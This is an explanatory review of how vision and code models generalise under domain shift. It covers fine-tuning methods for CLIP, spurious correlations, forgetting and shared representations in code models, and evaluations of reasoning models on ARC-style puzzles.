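Kumar and colleagues compared three procedures on ten shifted test sets, using CLIP models and networks pretrained in other ways. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For DomainNet, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings.

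| Procedure | Average, in-distribution | Average, shifted | DomainNet, in-distribution | DomainNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything | 85.1 | 59.3 | 84.5 | 55.5 |
| Train the output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 89.4 | 79.7 |
| Train the output layer, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 | 91.6 | 80.7 |

For a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, updating every layer instead of just the output layer raised accuracy on ImageNet from 79.7% to 81.7% but lowered it on ImageNet-R from 70.6% to 52.4%. Stopping training earlier did not close the gap, even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test sets to choose the stopping point. Full fine-tuning then averaged 61.3% on those sets, compared with 67.1% for training only the output layer.

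Full fine-tuning did better on ImageNetV2 and on another test set that closely resembles the training data. This fits the theory, which applies when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. The measured changes in the features fit the theory less well. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of shifted images 89% as far as those of in-distribution images, while the linear theory predicts a much larger difference. Training the output layer first reduced both movements to less than a tenth, so it did protect the features, though the exact mechanism is uncertain.

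### Averaging the old and new weights

CLIP can classify images without a new output layer. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, use this original model to repair a fine-tuned one. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes the model as usual and then averages each weight with its original value:

θ = (1 − α)·θ(original) + α·θ(fine-tuned).

With α = 0.5, a weight that went from 0.2 to 0.6 in fine-tuning becomes 0.4. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than the fine-tuned model. Averaging works here because the fine-tuned model started from the original, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Averaging two unrelated networks usually produces one with poor accuracy, because their neurons do not correspond.

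The large CLIP model in the study scored 76.2% on ImageNet before fine-tuning and averaged 73.3% on five shifted test sets. Training a new output layer on the frozen features raised the ImageNet score to 85.4% but lowered the average on the shifted sets to 71.8%. Accuracy rose by almost 6 points on the new photographs of ImageNetV2 and fell by almost 5 on renditions. Freezing the features therefore does not preserve all of CLIP's robustness, possibly because an output layer fitted to photographs depends on features that drawings lack.

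WiSE-FT improved accuracy under shift by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods and raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. On six other shifts, including satellite images from new regions and wildlife photographs from new cameras, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.7 to 23.2 points. Accuracy on the original distributions fell by at most 0.3 points. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the new domain, which avoids tuning α on labels from that domain.

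### A harder test for CLIP

WiSE-FT depends on the original model performing well on the new domain, and CLIP recognizes drawings well largely because its training data included drawings. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to test CLIP on less familiar domains. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet, tested it on 33 datasets, and scored how much each dataset's images and class names differed from ImageNet's. Fine-tuning helped less on datasets that differed more.

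They also created a version of CLIP that had partly forgotten DomainNet. They trained a small classifier to tell DomainNet images from random noise, and trained the encoder to make this impossible. At the same time, they trained the model on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its other abilities. Its accuracy on DomainNet sketches was 45.5%, compared with 57.2% after training on the captioned images alone. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch hardly fell.

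Son and colleagues propose a fine-tuning method called CLIP-DCA. It adds a second output to the image encoder and trains that output to match descriptions of an image's style. Another loss discourages correlation between this output and the one used for classification, so the encoder can retain information about style while the classifier learns to ignore it. To get examples of different styles, they used a language model to suggest 512 kinds of picture, such as pixel art, and an image generator to make eight of each.

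The table shows the percentage accuracy of the model that had partly forgotten DomainNet. "Captions" means fine-tuning included the 595,000 captioned images as well as ImageNet.

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Average of 33 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 30.7 | 18.2 | 52.7 | 45.5 |
| Ordinary | 69.8 | 34.7 | 15.0 | 52.6 | 43.6 |
| Ordinary, with captions | 70.6 | 38.5 | 17.6 | 57.5 | 49.0 |
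| WiSE-FT | 72.9 | 40.0 | 9.4 | 43.0 | not tested |
| CLIP-DCA | 75.3 | 40.3 | 22.3 | 60.3 | 48.6 |
| CLIP-DCA, with captions | 75.1 | 42.2 | 22.9 | 62.2 | 52.1 |

Adding the captioned images to ordinary fine-tuning raised its average by 5.4 points. CLIP-DCA, trained with the same images, averaged another 3.1 points higher, so the added data helped more than the new method. DANN, which removes domain information from the encoder itself, averaged 47.5% with captions, slightly less than ordinary fine-tuning.

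WiSE-FT did much worse than ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. But the WiSE-FT model had a new output layer, while the ordinary one kept CLIP's text encoder for classification. The comparison does not include the WiSE-FT model before weight averaging, so it can't show whether averaging caused the worse results.

The generated pictures may also restore some of the knowledge that the researchers had removed, because the image generator was trained on web data that includes many drawings. The pictures alone don't explain the gain, since training on them without the loss that separates style from class raised the average by only 0.1 points. But the full method could still depend on having pictures in styles that resemble the test sets. When applied to the original CLIP, every method that fine-tuned the whole model, including CLIP-DCA, did worse than the untuned model on the datasets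 furthest from ImageNet.

### Forgetting in code models

Fine-tuning a code model on one programming language can weaken its performance in others, a form of catastrophic forgetting. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) compares two ways of fine-tuning on a single language. LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, lowered performance in the other languages by 7.0% on average. Training only neurons identified as specific to the target language lowered it by 2.6%.

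The narrower update protected the other languages without giving up the gain in Python. After fine-tuning on Python, the model solved 46% of Python problems within three attempts with the narrower update, compared with 42% with LoRA.

Forgetting is not always large. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, LoRA-style training on the rare programming language FORM adjusted only 0.5% of the parameters of Qwen3-8B, an open language model. The model's score on 164 Python problems fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, a difference of one problem, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell by 2.6 points. Specialising Code Llama and StarCoder in Python also did little harm to their performance in other languages. These studies used different models, data and amounts of training, so it is unclear from them which difference prevented forgetting.

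*Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) describes models that read a program and predict a number, such as the memory it will use. Fine-tuning on 1,024 more programs in one programming language did not necessarily improve predictions, even for that language. The researchers suspect forgetting, but they also note that the model had already trained on plenty of similar code and may have had little left to learn.

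Mixing some of the original training data into fine-tuning, known as replay, is a more direct remedy. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that replay greatly reduces forgetting, and that a language model can generate suitable text itself when the original data are unavailable. A model with limited capacity still has to forget something. The captioned images in the CLIP experiments probably helped in a similar way, because they resemble CLIP's original data. Replay preserves skills the model already has, unlike the parallel programs in Parallel-SFT, which are meant to spread a new skill across programming languages.

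### How to test a claimed gain

These results suggest four checks for a method that is supposed to improve transfer.

1. **Look for domain contamination.** Search all the training data for the test domain, including the data behind any pretrained weights or image generator. Removing near-copies of test images is not enough, as the renditions left in LAION showed.
2. **Hold out whole domains.** Leave out every sketch, or every Go program, instead of a random share of each domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends several test domains, since a method may suit one of them by chance.
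3. **Choose settings without target labels.** Fix the selection rule in advance, using only the training domains. Information can also leak when researchers adjust the range of settings after seeing test results, a risk that remains even under DomainBed's rules.
4. **Compare with ordinary training.** Give both methods the same starting weights, data, augmentation and number of trials. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that equal tuning and the coverage of the data can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Report accuracy before and after the shift over several runs, not just the size of the drop.

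## Is the failure memorised surface correlation or missing abstraction?

Neither memorised surface correlation nor missing abstraction explains all the failures, partly because each explanation combines two different claims. Networks that follow a misleading cue often encode the right one as well. In some tests, refitting only the last layer recovers most of the lost accuracy, but this does little to improve accuracy on drawings. Code models can represent equivalent programs similarly and still fail to transfer a skill from one programming language to another.

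### Four claims in one debate

"Memorised surface correlation" can mean that a network stored particular examples, or that it learned a general but superficial rule, such as "grass means cow". "Missing abstraction" can mean that the network encodes a cow's shape but gives it too little weight in the output layer, or that it has no shared representation for photographed and drawn cows.

| Claim | Prediction for a new domain | Experiment that tests it |
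|---|---|---|
| The network stored particular examples | It succeeds only on inputs close to training examples | Remove the closest training examples and retrain |
| It learned superficial correlations | It succeeds wherever the correlation still holds and fails where it breaks | Change the cue and leave everything else alone |
| Its output layer neglects the right features | It fails at first but recovers once the output layer changes | Freeze the features and refit the output layer |
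| It has no representation shared across domains | Learning in one domain brings little gain in the other | Check whether equivalent inputs from the two domains have similar representations |

More than one claim can be true of the same network, and there is no sharp distinction between storing examples and learning correlations. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that adding a pattern to one to three training images, in datasets of at least 50,000, can be enough to create a spurious correlation. The network generalises from those few images, giving the associated class a higher probability when the pattern appears on other images.

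In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that enough training data or built-in knowledge can produce any level of skill at a task, so skill alone is weak evidence of the ability to generalise. CLIP's accuracy on drawings illustrates this, since it looked like generalisation but fell when researchers removed drawings from the training data. Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

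Melanie Mitchell's group asks whether a system that succeeds at a task has grasped the concept behind it. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) write that AI systems still lack the human ability to form and abstract concepts, and that researchers rarely check in depth whether a system that passes a test has this ability. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) call abstract representations fundamental to robust generalisation. Kempf and colleagues reached a similar view of CLIP after finding that it used partly separate circuits for doodles.

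Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that ordinary training usually produces good enough features, and that the problem is how the output layer weights them.

### Refitting the output layer

Their main example is Waterbirds, a dataset of images of land and water birds on land or water backgrounds. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images show a land bird on water or a water bird on land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the network's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handles worst.

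Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on all the images in the ordinary way. They then froze the network and replaced its output layer with one fitted on a small set of validation images, with equal numbers of all four combinations. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets, using a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero, and averaged the resulting weights.

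Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO, which trains the whole network. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination is in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background is a useful cue on typical images.

The remedy works because the network's score for a class is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as Kirichenko and colleagues found. Suppose that in an image of a water bird on land, the bird contributes +2 towards "water bird" and the land contributes −3 (the numbers are invented). The total is −1, so the network answers "land bird". If a new output layer shrinks the land's contribution to −0.5, the total becomes +1.5 and the network answers correctly, although no feature has changed.

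Another experiment removed the backgrounds from the test images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for networks trained on different images.

| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Plain grey background | 75.2 | 95.5 |

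The network that never saw a mismatch in training did very badly when bird and background disagreed, but it recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the others did. The correlation does not explain every error, though. The network in the last row was trained on grey backgrounds, so it cannot have learned a link between background and bird, but backgrounds still reduced its worst-group accuracy to 75.2%.

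All four networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned the bird features then. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained smaller networks without pretraining on a version of the digit-and-photograph test. When the digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new output layer could still classify images accurately by the harder cue if that cue was another digit or a piece of clothing. It did poorly when the cue was a photograph of a car or truck, but if the digit matched the label only 99% of the time, its accuracy even on those photographs was close to the best achievable. Simplicity bias can therefore stop a network from learning a feature at all, but in these tests it did so only when the easy cue had no exceptions and the other cue was much harder.

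The same method recovers little accuracy on drawings. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and refitted its output layer on ordinary and stylised photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 23.8% to 27.2%, compared with 27.6% when the whole network was trained on the same mixture. (These figures are below the 36% in Hendrycks and colleagues' test, perhaps because predictions could come from all 1,000 ImageNet classes.) Refitting the output layer helped almost as much as training the whole network, but the network still misclassified nearly three quarters of the ImageNet-R images.

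The new output layer was not trained on drawings, though, so this result doesn't show how much the frozen features encode about them. Kirichenko and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues that got strong results by training the last layer on the target domain. Even that does not prove that the two domains share a representation, because a network could encode photographed dogs and drawn dogs in different features, and an output layer trained on both could learn to use each set.

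Refitting also requires knowing which cue is misleading and collecting labelled examples in which it no longer predicts the answer. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that retraining a model or labelling more data is often impractical in fields such as medicine. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a 2023 extension by Qiu and colleagues that needs no balanced set and gives more weight to held-out training examples with a high loss. This can only work if the training data contain some exceptions to the misleading correlation.

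Refitting is also harder when the features are mixed. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) introduced a "neuron spurious score", which estimates how strongly a neuron depends on spurious features. They applied it to convolutional networks and vision transformers, and found that the networks only partly separate spurious features from the rest, and that the degree of separation varies with the architecture. They concluded that the assumptions behind existing remedies are incomplete. If a neuron responds to both the bird and the water, as the theory of feature contamination predicts, reducing its weight also discards some evidence about the bird.

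### What programs in different languages share

Code models offer a more direct test of shared representations, because the same program can exist in several languages. Utpala, Gu and Chen (2023), in *Language Agnostic Code Embeddings*, treat a model's representation of a program as a sum,

e = s + a,

where s depends on the programming language and a on what the program does. If s is the same for every program in a language, averaging over many unrelated Python programs gives an estimate of Python's s, and subtracting it leaves a. A more flexible method finds the few directions in which the languages' averages differ from one another and removes those directions from every representation. Neither method needs translated programs, and about 100 samples per language are enough.

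Utpala and colleagues tested how well five models could find a program's equivalent in another programming language. The score is 100 times the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct program in the results. The table shows the scores for CodeT5+.

| Programs searched | Original representations | Language average subtracted | Language directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target language only | 89.5 | 91.4 | 91.1 |
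| Several languages, without the query's own | 49.0 | 55.0 | 58.1 |
| Several languages, including the query's own | 29.9 | 34.6 | 41.7 |

When all the candidates were in one language, the model usually ranked the right program first or close to it, so its representations contained something that equivalent programs share. When the candidates included the query's own language, unrelated programs in that language often ranked higher. Removing the language component raised scores by up to 17 points across the models and tasks, so the weight of that component explained part of the failure. Even then, the score in the hardest condition was less than half the score for a single target language.

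Subtracting the average made results worse for three of the five models, which suggests that the average also contains some meaning. No method in this test improved UniXcoder's results, probably because its pretraining had already aligned programs in different languages.

Larger language models show a similar mixture of shared and separate parts. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B translating programs. The study converted each layer's activations into the words the model would output if it stopped at that layer. While CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, its intermediate layers produced "range", "until" and "interval", which belong to neither language but describe what the loop does.

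They also measured how often a program's representation was closer to its own translation than to any other program. Just before the final layer, the average was about 90%. The programs came from the teaching site GeeksforGeeks, where solutions in different languages usually have the same variable names and comments, so some of these matches may be due to shared names. Most datasets of equivalent programs come from this site, and the search results for CodeT5+ may have the same weakness.

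Kargaran and colleagues looked for language-specific neurons, meaning those often active on one or two languages and rarely on others. Switching off such neurons in Llama 3.1 usually hurt the model's text predictions more in that language than in others. For C# and Java the difference was small, and in CodeLlama the method clearly isolated only the neurons for English. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that these languages share most of their neurons with others.

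The selection method may be part of the reason. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* reports that switching off the "Java neurons" selected this way slightly improved Llama 3.1's Java performance. The paper's own method also uses each neuron's effect on the model's loss, and it isolated a set of 1,008 Java neurons. Switching those off reduced the share of Java problems solved within three attempts from 49.4% to 27.4% and hardly changed the Python score. Switching off 315 Go neurons reduced the Go score from 34.8% to 4.3% and left the Java score unchanged.

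Removing about 12,000 neurons that mattered in every language, less than 1% of the total, reduced the scores for all five languages to zero. Removing the same number at random left scores of 8% to 21%, so the damage depended on which neurons were removed as well as how many. The split between shared and specific neurons also differs between models. In Llama 3.1, removing the Python neurons cut the JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%, but in the larger Qwen2.5-Coder the JavaScript score almost didn't change.

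These results count against the claim that code models form no shared representation of common languages. They also show that a shared representation is not enough for transfer, since reinforcement learning in one language brought Llama 3.1 8B little improvement in others. Wu and colleagues found that training on parallel programs made the representations of equivalent code more similar and improved transfer, so the degree of sharing may matter more than whether there is any. Transfer can also occur without relying on shared activations, as when coding agents produced Brainfuck code using Python generators saved in files.

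### The intended rule or another that works

When a model explains its answers, researchers can compare the rule it states with the intended one. The ConceptARC puzzles suit this comparison because each focuses on one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Moskvichev and colleagues based them on Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) and designed them to test whether a solver understands a concept well enough to use it in different settings. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

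In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models 480 of these puzzles, with each colour written as a number. They asked for the rule as well as the answer, and classified the rules by hand as intended, unintended but valid for the examples, or incorrect. The table shows results for models that could also run Python. The human data came from an earlier study that showed the puzzles as images.

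| Solver | Correct grids (%) | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | about 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | about 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | about 19 |
| People | 73.0 | about 7 |

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent numbers, sort them and return the second smallest. It fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but it could fail if the colours were numbered differently, even though the picture would be the same. Claude picked up this superficial correlation from a handful of examples in a prompt, with no change to its weights.

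When the models saw images instead of numbers, they had the opposite problem and found the abstraction more often than they could apply it. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%, partly because the models had trouble reading the size of the grid.

A model's stated rule might not describe how it reached its answer, but the grid did follow from the rule in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined. Variation between runs is a more serious limit. In a subset of puzzles repeated three times, the rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of eligible cases, so the percentages describe tendencies rather than a fixed strategy for each puzzle.

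### Newer models on the same kind of puzzle

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, September 2026), by part of the same group, tested newer models more broadly. It added five tasks to each of 400 public ARC puzzles. The model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of the original puzzles but passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five on more than 8%.

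Chance explains part of this drop, because a model that passes each task 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. A further experiment tested whether variety matters by running more trials on 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tasks, and in 20.2% of trials with one task repeated five times. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from unreliability on a single task, though variety revealed some additional ones. The five extra tasks also have no human score, so nobody knows how often people would pass them all.

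*PotARCin* also reports that models often contradict a rule they have correctly written as a program. When the program was right and the answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed in only 21% of cases on the public puzzles. But a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program, so this figure adds little to the fact that the model made a mistake. Each task also began in a fresh conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again. The result shows that a model can find a rule in one conversation and fail to use it in another, not that it knowingly breaks its own rule.

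In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) examined the models' internal workings. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open models they tested, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

The researchers recorded the model's activations just after the third example and compared puzzles in pairs. A score of 50% would mean that puzzles sharing a property are no closer together than other puzzles. In a late-middle layer, the score was 73.4% for puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and 64.5% for those with the same concept. Visual similarity explained little of the operation score, which was still 71.6% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model therefore represents something more abstract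 than the appearance of the grids, though not mainly the concepts the designers had in mind.

An orderly representation does not guarantee correct answers. Mondorf and colleagues also trained VARC, a network with only 18 million parameters, from scratch on the three examples from each puzzle. Its representations of the puzzles grouped operations even more clearly, at 86.2%, but it solved only 17.6% of the grids. With 24 examples per puzzle it solved 77.4%, more than any of the large models, which had only three. This is close to what Chollet meant by buying skill with data. Mondorf and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational, because they did not alter the representations to see whether the answers changed.

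### Do people do anything different?

People use surface cues too. About 7% of the correct human answers in the ConceptARC study rested on an unintended or incorrect rule, and the true share could be higher, because roughly 19% of the rules given with correct answers were unclear, missing or otherwise unclassifiable. People also saw colours, while the models in the main comparison were given numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given the numbers might find the same shortcuts, which nobody has tested. They reply that they are questioning whether high scores on the numerical version prove humanlike abstraction, as others had concluded.

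Prior exposure also complicates the comparison between people and networks. An adult who recognises a sketch of a dog has usually seen thousands of drawings, so a network trained only on photographs has a disadvantage unrelated to abstraction. Chollet argues that a fair comparison should control for what both sides already know. He designed ARC to rely only on knowledge close to what people are born with, such as the idea of an object or a small number. That control has weakened since the puzzles became public. According to *PotARCin*, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on some of them.

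The comparison with people is relevant to whether "abstraction" is the right name for what models lack, but it does not change how models perform on a new domain. A rule based on colour numbers fails when the numbers change, whether a person or a model uses it.
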